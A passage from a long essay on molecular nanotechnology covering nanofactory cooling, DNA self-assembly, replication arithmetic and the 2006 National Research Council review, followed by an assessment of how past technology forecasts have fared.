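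Bacteria and chips can produce heat at these rates because they are small or thin. The heat something produces grows with its volume, but the heat has to leave through its surface. Freitas estimates that working robot arms would produce about 10⁹ watts per cubic meter. For a slab of such machinery that conducts heat as well as diamond and is cooled on both faces, this gives:

| Thickness of slab | Heat through each square centimeter of face | Extra temperature at the center |
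|---|---|---|
| 1 micron | 0.05 watts | less than a millionth of a degree |
| 1 millimeter | 50 watts | 0.06 degrees |
| 1 centimeter | 500 watts | 6 degrees |
| 10 centimeters | 5,000 watts | 600 degrees |

Real machinery is full of gaps and would conduct heat less well, so it would run hotter than these temperatures. A single arm would still lose its heat easily to its surroundings. A large block of arms would be harder to cool, and the solution is to run coolant through channels in the block so that no part of it is far from one.

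Drexler proposed cooling through branching channels, somewhat like blood vessels. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* lists them at 10,000 watts per square centimeter, compared with 100 for passive cooling. The coolant would be a light hydrocarbon liquid carrying tiny capsules of ice. Freitas explains that the capsules would have flexible shells so the ice could melt and refreeze repeatedly, and that their surfaces would keep them from clumping. Melting ice stays at the same temperature while absorbing about seven times as much heat as the same volume of water absorbs when it warms by 10 °C.

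Phoenix estimates that the whole coolant mixture can absorb 120 megajoules of heat per cubic meter. Drexler's example factory would need about 11 milliliters of it a second, or roughly two teaspoons, and Phoenix's would need a little under two liters a second. A factory that built a kilogram in one second and released one electronvolt of heat per atom would need 67 liters in that time.

Some coolant channels in Phoenix's design are only 1 by 16 microns across, and the pressure needed to push liquid through them grows with the square of their length. A single set of channels running the length of the factory would require very high pressure, so he divided the factory into eight slabs with separate coolant supplies. The coolant could then flow at about a centimeter a second under a pressure difference of six atmospheres. This seems workable on paper, although nobody has built such a network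 or tested whether the capsules would clog it.

Cooling would be far harder if the chemistry worked only at the temperatures CBN has used. A refrigerator that moves heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature needs at least 74 joules of work for each joule it removes, and real ones need several times more. Removing 1.3 kilowatts of heat would take at least 96 kilowatts of power. Diamond also conducts heat about 200 times worse near 3 kelvin than at room temperature, by Freitas's figures. At 77 kelvin, the minimum power is only about 4 kilowatts, and diamond conducts heat close to its best. CBN has removed silicon at 77 kelvin but has so far managed to place carbon only near 4 kelvin.

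Chilling only the arms would not avoid this problem. Freitas calculates that a cold box one micron wide inside a diamond machine would warm up in about a nanosecond. Keeping it cold would require coolant to flow through it at about 1,000 meters a second, close to the speed of sound in most liquids.

### Heat as a limit on swarms

Freitas also argued that heat limits how many nanorobots the world could run. He estimated that people could release about 10¹⁵ watts worldwide before seriously disturbing the climate, compared with the 1.2 × 10¹³ watts that civilization used in 1998. If active nanorobots produce 10⁷ watts per cubic meter, the limit allows 10⁸ cubic meters of them. Shared among ten billion people, that is about ten liters each, producing 100 kilowatts. He thought it was misleading to talk of controlling "mole quantities" of nanorobots, meaning some 10²³ or more, since about 100 moles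 of even low-powered ones would reach the limit.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) applied similar reasoning to the fear that runaway replicators might consume all living things. He assumed they would use about 100 megajoules to convert each kilogram of living matter. If they could release no more than 10¹⁵ watts of heat, they could convert at most ten million kilograms a second worldwide, however fast each one could copy itself.

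McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether that heat would hold the replicators back by forcing them to work at higher temperatures. The doubt is reasonable, because runaway machines would not have to stay within a limit people set to protect the climate. They would slow down only when the heat began to damage them or interfere with their chemistry. A factory has the same physical limit, but its owner can choose to run it more slowly.

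## Whether the machines could be assembled, and in useful numbers

Every estimate of a nanofactory's speed and heat assumes that someone has already built the factory. Critics give two reasons to doubt that anyone could. One is that a machine with many different parts will not assemble itself. The other is that the soft, wet machines that do assemble themselves provide no way to build the stiff, dry ones that Drexler wants.

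### Parts that find their own places

In self-assembly, random thermal motion brings parts together and selective binding holds them in place, so no machine has to position them. Many virus shells form this way from copies of one or a few kinds of protein, which drift through water and collide in every orientation. Most collisions bring together surfaces that don't match, and heat quickly separates them. When matching surfaces meet, several weak attractions together hold the proteins in place long enough for others to join. Each protein meets its neighbors at a fixed angle, so the growing sheet curves and closes into a shell.

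How long a part stays in place depends heavily on the number of attractions holding it. Suppose each attraction has an energy of 10 kT and thermal motion jolts the part about 10¹³ times a second. A part with one attraction would come loose in about two billionths of a second, but a part with four would stay for more than six hours. Because misplaced parts usually form fewer attractions, most of them come loose on their own, while correctly placed parts tend to stay.

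Chemists use the same principle in DNA origami. Hundreds of short "staple" strands fold one long "scaffold" strand (Nano Magazine, *DNA origami hits the big time*, 2017). A staple matches separate stretches of the scaffold and pulls them together when it binds. *Programmable self-assembly of three-dimensional nanostructures from 10,000 unique components* (Ong, Hanikel and colleagues, 2017) gives the size of a typical origami as about 200 strands and 5 million daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom).

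### Why variety makes assembly harder

The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains why self-assembly gets harder as structures grow. At a given temperature, simple self-assembly cannot reduce its error rate below the level set by thermal motion. If each part has a 0.1 percent chance of ending up wrong, a structure of 1,000 parts will be flawless about 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one of 10,000 parts will be flawless about once in 22,000 attempts. Cooling the mixture reduces errors but soon makes assembly too slow.

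Parts can also run out. *Optimal interactions for addressable self-assembly* (McAsey, Tadwalkar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a mixture of two each of parts A, B and C, enough for two triangles. If an A joins a B, the other B joins a C, and the last A and C join each other, the mixture contains three pairs and no loose parts. No triangle can then form until a pair breaks up, which can take an extremely long time if the bonds are strong.

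Their remedy is to use just enough strong bonds to connect all the parts without forming a closed loop. In the triangle, A–B and B–C would be strong and A–C weak. Any fragments that form can then always combine into complete triangles. McAsey and colleagues proved that this works for any target structure and calculated yields of 87 to 94 percent for targets of six to nine parts. However, they assumed that parts bind only to their intended neighbors, which is harder to arrange with thousands of kinds of part. *Stochastic Yield Catastrophe in Delay-Facilitated Self-Assembly* (2026) finds that random fluctuations can also cut the yield sharply when a process makes only a few copies, even in conditions that normally favor assembly.

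Viruses avoid much of this difficulty by reusing a few kinds of part. Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026), in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, note that designs in which every part is unique are costly and hard to scale up. But some shapes allow less reuse than others. Four identical blocks can form a square, because each binds the next at a right angle and the fourth binds the first. A straight row of identical blocks can keep growing, so a row of exactly four needs more than one kind of block. Reuse can also speed up assembly. In one example from *Simultaneous optimization of assembly time and yield in programmable self-assembly* (2025), a shape made from seven kinds of part formed faster than the same shape made from eleven, although the seven kinds could also form 66 wrong structures.

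A nanofactory would be repetitive too, since it might contain 10¹⁶ copies of the same arm. But even the smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 100 moving parts, and many of them would have to be different from one another.

### The largest DNA structures

DNA gives the best evidence of how far self-assembly can go with many different parts:

| Structure | Different parts | Mass (billions of daltons) | Share completed |
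|---|---|---|---|
| Origami joined four at a time | 64 origami | about 0.3 | about 2% |
| Block of DNA bricks, 2017 | 33,511 strands | 0.54 | just over 1% |
| Crisscross sheet, 2022 | 1,022 origami | 5.4 | over 22% |

Ong and colleagues made the block from short strands that bind directly to each other, without a scaffold. It measures more than 100 nanometers on every side. They got their best results by keeping the mixture at a nearly constant temperature for five to seven days. They thought even larger blocks might be possible, but they didn't try because of the cost of buying so many different strands.

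Wintersinger, Minev and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-micron crisscross structures from combinatorially assembled DNA-origami slats*, describe how yield fell when an earlier method joined origami in stages, from about 93 percent for groups of four to 48 percent for groups of 16 and 2 percent for groups of 64. Their own method uses long, thin origami called slats, which lie across one another in layers. A slat binds very weakly at each crossing and stays only if it crosses many others at once, up to 16 in this work. Two loose slats that meet soon separate, so growth begins only from a "seed" that holds the first slats in position. This prevents more sheets from starting than the available slats can complete.

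The largest sheet was about two microns across and contained roughly half a billion atoms, about 25 times as many as Drexler's smallest assembler. The team added around 200 slats at a time and waited about 60 hours before adding more. The final yield after six stages was 22 percent, so about 78 percent of the sheets survived each stage.

The team counted a large sheet as complete if its corners and middle looked filled in microscope images, so a complete sheet could still have missing slats. In smaller squares of 64 slats, about 97 percent of the slats were in place after roughly three days. At that rate, the large sheet would be missing about 30. Each slat has gaps too, because any given staple is missing from about 10 to 20 percent of typical origami. Such gaps are acceptable in a sheet, but they would probably stop a gearbox from working.

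Unwanted binding is the next obstacle. Aquilina, Katzmeier and colleagues found that slats can line up side by side and stick together in clumps (*A computational framework for designing micron-scale crisscross DNA megastructures*, 2026). They wrote a program that tries many ways of assigning binding sequences to the slats, keeps the best ones, changes them at random and repeats. For a flower-shaped structure of 192 slats, the worst assignments gave almost no complete flowers, while the best gave about 65 in a typical microscope image. The team also built a seven-layer bird from 368 different slats, with a wingspan of about two microns.

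Machines already do some of the organizing in this work. To prepare one 192-slat design, a laboratory robot made more than 12,000 liquid transfers. People then purified the slats and combined them in groups. The National Research Council had noted in 2006 that practical manufacturing would need such sorting and purification, and that there was no sharp line between self-assembly and more elaborate methods.

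Structures with fewer kinds of parts can be much larger. *Self-assembled cell-scale containers made from DNA origami membranes* reports hollow containers of more than 40 billion daltons, made from copies of a single origami design.

It is therefore no longer reasonable to say that large structures with a thousand different parts can't assemble themselves. But these structures mostly just hold a shape, and some don't hold it very well. Aquilina and colleagues found that designs with slats at right angles tend to lean over, like a bookcase without a back, and that triangular designs are stiffer.

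### Moving arms and molecular assembly lines

Some self-assembled structures do move. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich reported a DNA arm, about 25 nanometers long, on a DNA base plate. Electric fields turned the arm within milliseconds, and the arm carried small particles over tens of nanometers. This is a form of positional control, but moving a particle between docking sites is far less demanding than pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen atom.

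Chemists have also built a crude imitation of the ribosome. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described a ring that travels along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. The machine took about a day and a half to do this, whereas a ribosome adds several amino acids every second. It also removed the amino acids from its track as it went, so it could make only one chain. Still, chemistry is very good at making small machines in large numbers, and about 10¹⁸ of these worked at once in a flask, making a milligram or so of product.

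Protein designers have started to make mechanical parts. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published designed proteins that assemble into a ring around an axle. Images showed the ring in several positions, but it had no fuel to drive it in one direction.

The distinction between moving and doing work is central to *The Future of Molecular Machines* (Aprahamian, 2020). Aprahamian compares a molecular switch to a cyclist who pedals forward and then backward by the same amount, ending where she began. A machine is more like a cyclist climbing a hill. Some switches have still moved larger objects. Molecules on a gold strip bent it by 35 nanometers when they contracted, and a crystal that bends in light turned a gearwheel a few millimeters wide. Aprahamian was hopeful about the field, but he thought chemists had "merely scratched the surface" and that making the molecules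 was sometimes the main bottleneck.

Most of this progress has come from working with thermal motion, as Jones recommended. In *When will artificial molecular machines start working for us?* (2011), the physicist Dean Astumian says that attempts to build precise machines by minimizing thermal noise "have not been notably successful". This is a fair account of where the results have come from, but it is weaker evidence about stiff machines in a vacuum, because nobody had the means to build and test one.

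### Keeping water and oxygen out

Jones's fifth challenge in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* is to keep a vacuum full of reactive tools clean while the factory takes in raw material and delivers its products. Stray molecules would stick to exposed surfaces, react with them and cause permanent damage. He wrote that anyone who has run an experiment in a vacuum knows that the connections to the outside cause all the problems.

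Drexler's sorting wheels are meant to solve this, but Jones considered them only a rough sketch. The main evidence that such devices can work is that pumps in cell membranes select particular molecules. Jones argued that these pumps work because they are flexible, and that they can tolerate mistakes. A cell's calcium pump distinguishes calcium from sodium fairly well but doesn't have to be perfect. He asked for a molecular design for a rigid pump or valve that would admit a chosen molecule and exclude water and oxygen with 100 percent efficiency.

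One reader suggested aiming for "6 sigma" instead, an industrial standard that usually means 3.4 failures per million. That would not be nearly good enough. Making a kilogram of carbon product requires about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules of acetylene, so at that rate nearly 10²⁰ stray molecules would get in, or about 8,500 for each of the factory's 10¹⁶ arms.

Several wheels in a row could remove far more stray molecules than one. If the raw material starts with equal numbers of stray and acetylene molecules, and each wheel reduces the ratio of strays to acetylene a thousandfold, then after five wheels each kilogram of product would bring in only one stray for every 400,000 arms. A factory with spare arms could probably keep running despite that, so Jones's demand for perfection seems too strict. Another reader proposed purifying the raw material with ordinary equipment first, which would reduce the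 number of wheels needed.

This calculation assumes that every wheel is equally effective, however rare the strays become, and it ignores leaks around the wheels and through the door where the product leaves. The CBN experiments don't test any of this, because each tool already had its load when it was used. One working wheel that let acetylene into a vacuum and kept water out would be much better evidence than the calculation.

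### From soft machines to hard ones

Jones's sixth challenge was to explain how anyone would get from existing technology to a nanofactory. He understood Drexler's plan as a jump from soft machines in water to hard machines in a vacuum. He wrote that these were "two completely incompatible environments", with incompatible design philosophies.

Drexler's answer is to make the change in stages, with each generation of machines building the next. He helped lead a project that produced a detailed version of this plan, Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007). It has three stages:

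- Engineers use ribosomes, self-assembly and scanning probes to make parts. DNA frameworks with about 1,000 binding sites hold the parts in place, and specially designed proteins attach them.
- Artificial machines working in a liquid make parts from ceramics, metals and semiconductors. The systems are about 100 nanometers across and have 1,000 components, including motors and controllers.
- Machines working without a liquid make complex products, from microns to meters across.

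Jones joined a working group for the project and called it "a step in the right direction". The middle stage is the most important reply to his objection, because its machines would still work in a liquid while making harder materials. Living things make bone and shell in water, which is some reason to think this is possible. The National Research Council also pointed to synthetic chains of amino acids that hold rigid shapes, and to enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures outside the usual range for life.

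The crisscross sheets have as many components as the plan's second stage requires, but they lack the motors and controllers that stage includes. Nobody appears to have built an artificial molecular machine that makes ceramic or metal parts to order.

Protein design was long an obstacle, but Drexler argues that it no longer is, as the title of AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* suggests. His route still relies on self-assembled molecular 3D printers, according to Mindplex's *Launching MSEP*, which introduces software for designing molecular machines and simulating them atom by atom.

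Protein is typically a few hundred times more flexible than diamond, and better design will not make it as stiff. Heat would move the tip of a protein rod ten nanometers long and three nanometers thick by about 0.27 nanometers, compared with about 0.014 nanometers for a diamond rod of the same size. The protein rod would be a poor tool for placing single atoms.

A protein machine could still place larger blocks that bind selectively. It would only have to bring each block close to the right site, where matching surfaces would align and bind. This is probably the most promising way to begin Drexler's route. The difficulty comes later, when the blocks have to form machines stiffer than the one that placed them.

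Freitas and Merkle's route avoids the change of environment by using scanning probes in a vacuum from the start. They also suggested in 2004 that ordinary chemistry could supply blocks of 10 to 100 atoms, so that the probes would not have to place every atom separately. The tools in the CBN experiments are somewhat like these blocks, because chemists make them in flasks. According to the website of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in 2025 published the first known attempt to describe a complete experimental pathway to a nanofactory. The Collaboration also acknowledges that "a great many technical challenges" remain.

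The direct route has a clearer starting point, because its first steps already work. But a scanning probe makes things one at a time.

### A gram of carbon

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single arm that places a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble it.

Replication changes the arithmetic completely. Suppose a machine contains a billion atoms and can copy itself at a million atoms a second. It finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, and then both machines start copying. After 60 doublings there are 2⁶⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, machines:

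| Doublings | Time | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms |
| 20 | 5.6 hours | about a million | 0.02 micrograms |
| 40 | 11 hours | about a trillion | 22 milligrams |
| 50 | 14 hours | about 10¹⁵ | 22 grams |
| 60 | 17 hours | about 10¹⁸ | 23 kilograms |

Half of the final mass appears in the last 1,000 seconds. If the machines wasted one electronvolt per atom, they would give off about 92 kilowatts of heat during that time, and the need to remove it would probably slow the last few doublings.

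Speed matters more when building the first machine. A laboratory microscope that placed two atoms a minute would take about 950 years to build a machine of a billion atoms. The smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* has only 20 million atoms, but would still take 19 years at that rate. The builders would also need far better reliability than CBN's 84 to 97 percent per step.

Low yields would not necessarily stop replication. If only one copy in a hundred worked, and the machines never wore out, reaching 23 kilograms would take about 48 days instead of 17 hours. The faulty copies would waste a huge amount of material. But real machines wear out, and each one would have to produce more than one working copy, on average, before it failed, or the population would shrink and die out. At a yield of 1 percent, each machine would have to make more than 100 copies, on average, before it failed.

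Bacteria meet this condition easily, so self-copying molecular machinery is possible. Freitas and Merkle also point to larger, artificial examples. A Japanese factory that opened in 1998 used robots to build about 1,000 smaller robots a year with little human help, and in 2002 engineers built a self-copying machine from LEGO. These examples refute the claim that only living things can replicate. However, both began with ready-made parts such as motors and bricks, whereas a nanofactory would have to make its parts from simple molecules.

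The alternative is to make a vast number of tools without replication. *Productive Nanosystems* recommended arrays of small positioning devices working side by side. A silicon wafer 30 centimeters wide could hold about 700 million positioners spaced ten microns apart. If each placed a million atoms a second, together they would need more than two years to make a gram. Devices that large would probably be much slower, and at 1,000 atoms a second each, they would need over 2,000 years.

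Such an array would be more useful for making the first small machines. At 1,000 atoms a second, each positioner could place the 20 million atoms of Drexler's smallest assembler in under six hours. But those machines would then have to replicate, or the array would have to keep running for centuries.

Self-assembly can already produce objects in the numbers required. About 80 milligrams of ordinary DNA origami contains 10¹⁶ separate objects, as many as the factory has arms, but they are too soft and imprecise to do the arms' work. Scanning probes offer the precision, but not in these numbers. Nobody has yet shown how to get both precision and numbers, either through replication or through a large enough array.

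### The 2006 review and later evidence

Congress had asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing materials and devices. The council's committee concluded that it was feasible for materials and moderately complex devices. Factories already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee added a broader question, whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

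The committee did not call Drexler's proposal impossible, but it found his arguments hard to evaluate because so few experiments had tested the main ideas, although they used accepted science. Scaling up from scanning probes to manufacturing was "still a daunting task", and most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to predict what such systems could eventually do. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovski's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets have reached space but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison reveals little about whether the committee expected the proposal to work.

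The National Academies report's most useful criticism was that a calculation can show a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. Drexler's parts might be easy to build with tools that didn't exist yet, but that didn't give researchers a plan for building them. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented this as encouraging. Jones had asked for much the same thing a few months earlier, writing that if he had to review a $50 million proposal, he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies.

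Researchers at CBN and in the DNA laboratories have now done some of those experiments. No one has yet connected the two kinds of work by having an artificial molecular machine make a working part for another machine. Researchers would learn more about replication from even a slow, unreliable demonstration than from another calculation of how fast replication could be.

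## How technology forecasts in general have fared

Defenders of a disputed technology often point to experts who called something impossible shortly before it happened. Freitas and Merkle liken the arguments against assemblers to old claims that nobody would ever fly in a heavier-than-air machine or reach the Moon. The experts in the usual examples made different kinds of mistake, so the examples are worth examining separately.

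### Newcomb and the flying machine

In 1901 Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that large flying machines are at a disadvantage. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be as small as possible, the work of a watchmaker, and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man, he wrote, would take "some new metal or some new force".

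He returned to the subject in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he argued that only speed keeps an airplane up, so a pilot who slowed down to land would fall "a dead mass".

Newcomb's scaling law is correct, but it shows only that bigger machines are harder to fly. It doesn't rule out one big enough to carry a man. A machine with doubled dimensions has to support twice as much weight on each square meter of wing. Because lift grows with the square of speed, it can do this by flying about 41 percent faster (√2 ≈ 1.41), which takes roughly 41 percent more engine power per kilogram. Human flight therefore depended on whether engines were light and powerful enough, and by 1903 gasoline engines were.

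Newcomb also pictured the wing as a metal sheet 20 meters square and a millimeter thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. Such a sheet made of aluminum would weigh about 1.1 tons and bend under its own weight. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings against each other with struts and wires, so the stiffness came from the structure rather than the material. A machine can slow down to land because a wing tilted upward can hold it up at a lower speed, and the brothers had already landed gliders hundreds of times.

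After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's claim that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make such journeys practicable. Because the claim was that no workable design existed using known means, one such design was enough to refute it. Newcomb never said that nature forbids flight. Today in Science History quotes him in October 1903 as thinking it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird.

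### Rutherford, Woolley and Leahy

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, which was to fire particles such as protons at nuclei. Nearly all the particles miss, so the process uses far more energy than it releases. But he did not foresee a reaction that could sustain itself. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split others. Chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of this splitting in December 1938, and a reactor in Chicago was running four years later.

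Richard Woolley became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1956 and dismissed talk of space travel as "utter bilge". He objected largely because of the cost. He doubted that anyone would pay for it, and he thought the money would teach people more about the universe if spent on telescopes. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik the next year, and its rivalry with the United States led both governments to fund space travel. Woolley had misjudged what governments would want rather than what rockets could do.

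Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, had once run the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1945, after the engineer Vannevar Bush explained the atomic bomb to Truman, Leahy said it would "never go off" and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. He admitted his error in his memoirs five years later. His expertise was in chemical explosives, which rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei, so it was little help in judging a bomb that splits nuclei. Freitas and Merkle suggest that organic chemists who comment on nanosystems may be in a similar position. The comparison seems unfair to critics like Smalley, because placing and bonding molecules is chemistry.

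### Failures of nerve and of imagination

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted such mistakes into two kinds in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke used Newcomb and Woolley as examples of failure of nerve and Rutherford as an example of failure of imagination.

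The distinction is more useful for explaining past errors than for making judgments now. In 1933, nobody could have known whether a vital fact about nuclear energy remained undiscovered. An undiscovered fact can also count against an invention, so the chance that one exists is no reason to expect any particular machine to work.

Clarke also separated inventions that people had long expected from discoveries that nobody could have expected. According to *Welcome to the Future*, his first example of an unexpected discovery was that of X-rays in 1895. Newcomb had similarly thought that someone asked in 1801 to imagine the coming century would probably have included a flying machine but not the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. He inferred that the inventions people have sought longest are not the ones that get made, but flight soon became a counterexample.

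### What the lists leave out

Lists of failed dismissals leave out the experts who were right, such as those who said that perpetual motion machines would not work. *Historical Perspective*, on a website about a wheel that supposedly turned forever, uses Newcomb's mistake to make the same point that defenders of assemblers make. The story is no better evidence for assemblers than it is for the wheel.

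Newcomb gave examples of ideas that were rightly dismissed. After people had tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle by the classical methods, mathematicians proved it impossible. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd, but the scientists were right. Newcomb warned that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference, and his mistake about airplanes doesn't refute that.

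The lists also leave out technologies that people promised and never delivered. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* mentions underwater cities and commuting by helicopter. Digging with nuclear explosives is another example. In 1962 the United States used one to blast a crater nearly 400 meters wide in the Nevada desert, which showed that the method was physically possible. But the explosion also spread radioactive fallout, and the program ended in the 1970s without digging any canals or harbors.

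A list of overly optimistic forecasts would be just as selective as a list of mistaken dismissals. The same essay notes that wireless telephones surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. A fairer test grades every prediction a forecaster made.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade the list. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), each expert rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

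About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite television broadcast directly to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and nuclear excavation.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that these innovations were coming. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, suggests otherwise. They would have bet on those at even money, give or take a factor of five. That is a probability between about 17 and 83 percent, so they must have given each innovation on the main list more than 83 percent.

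Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 percent were right in computers and communication, but 50 percent or fewer in every other field. He thought this was because the falling cost and rising power of electronics were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend a steady trend. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) used the forecasts of that decade to warn that electronics leads people to exaggerate how fast everything else is changing.

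### Why one study finds 14 percent and another 76

The largest studies grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. One of them, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion.

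Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted time span. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, even though the rule gave them more years of leeway.

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up that started with 300 documents and 2,279 forecasts. Analysts could check 1,055 of the forecasts. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be right.

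A study of military technology forecasts reached a much more favorable result. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written mostly in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own areas from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

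Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from the rules for judging forecasts. Kott and Perconti required only that a technology exist by 2020, so one that arrived 15 years early counted as a success. A system counted even if it wasn't widely used, as long as it had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in experimental service anywhere in the world. They also left out vague forecasts and removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made". But they published two years before the deadline, so some forecasts had less time to come true than the forecasters had allowed.

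The split between fields appeared here too, with forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaging 0.87 and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaging 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Kott and Perconti did not know the reason for the gap. They also pointed out that nobody had counted the technologies that appeared by 2020 without being predicted.

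### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people do when they are not professional forecasters. At his request, Arb Research went through about a third of the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and graded every prediction it could find. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. These are the figures for what technology would be able to do:

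| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, ignoring ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

Asimov's lead nearly disappears in the last column, which is a reason not to give it much weight. The graders also rated how surprising each prediction would have been at the time. On the most surprising predictions, again excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein only 1 of 17.

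Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers, as a group, were "mediocre" forecasters but not hopeless. He had picked them because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions. One reader replied that writers whose ideas about the future soon looked silly might never have become so famous, in which case his choice would still favor better forecasters. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

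### How much depends on the grader

Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D." and would be yours when you paid for it. Arb's grader took this to mean cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong, but a reader of Karnofsky's essay thought Heinlein meant that the technology would be ready as soon as someone funded it. The same reader objected to Arb marking as correct Heinlein's prediction that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The grader changed that score to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was clearly wrong.

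Graders can disagree widely about the same predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil with an accuracy of 86 percent, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded many futurists, went through the same list and got 7 percent. A gap that wide is better evidence of how much grading varies than of how accurate Kurzweil was.

Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 percent, but explained that Caplan mostly makes very cautious predictions and bets against rash ones, so a high score can mean the questions were easy. The relatively accurate forecasters in Luu's sample tended to know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, though Luu chose them from memory because they seemed to have done well.

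Software may make grading predictions less work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did. But Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so the agreement is weak evidence that either set of grades is correct.

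Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from existing studies, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti. Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others are too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and Muehlhauser was not persuaded by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues used for comparison. As of 2019 he had found no large study of varied forecasts ten or more years ahead that avoided these problems.

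### Using a base rate

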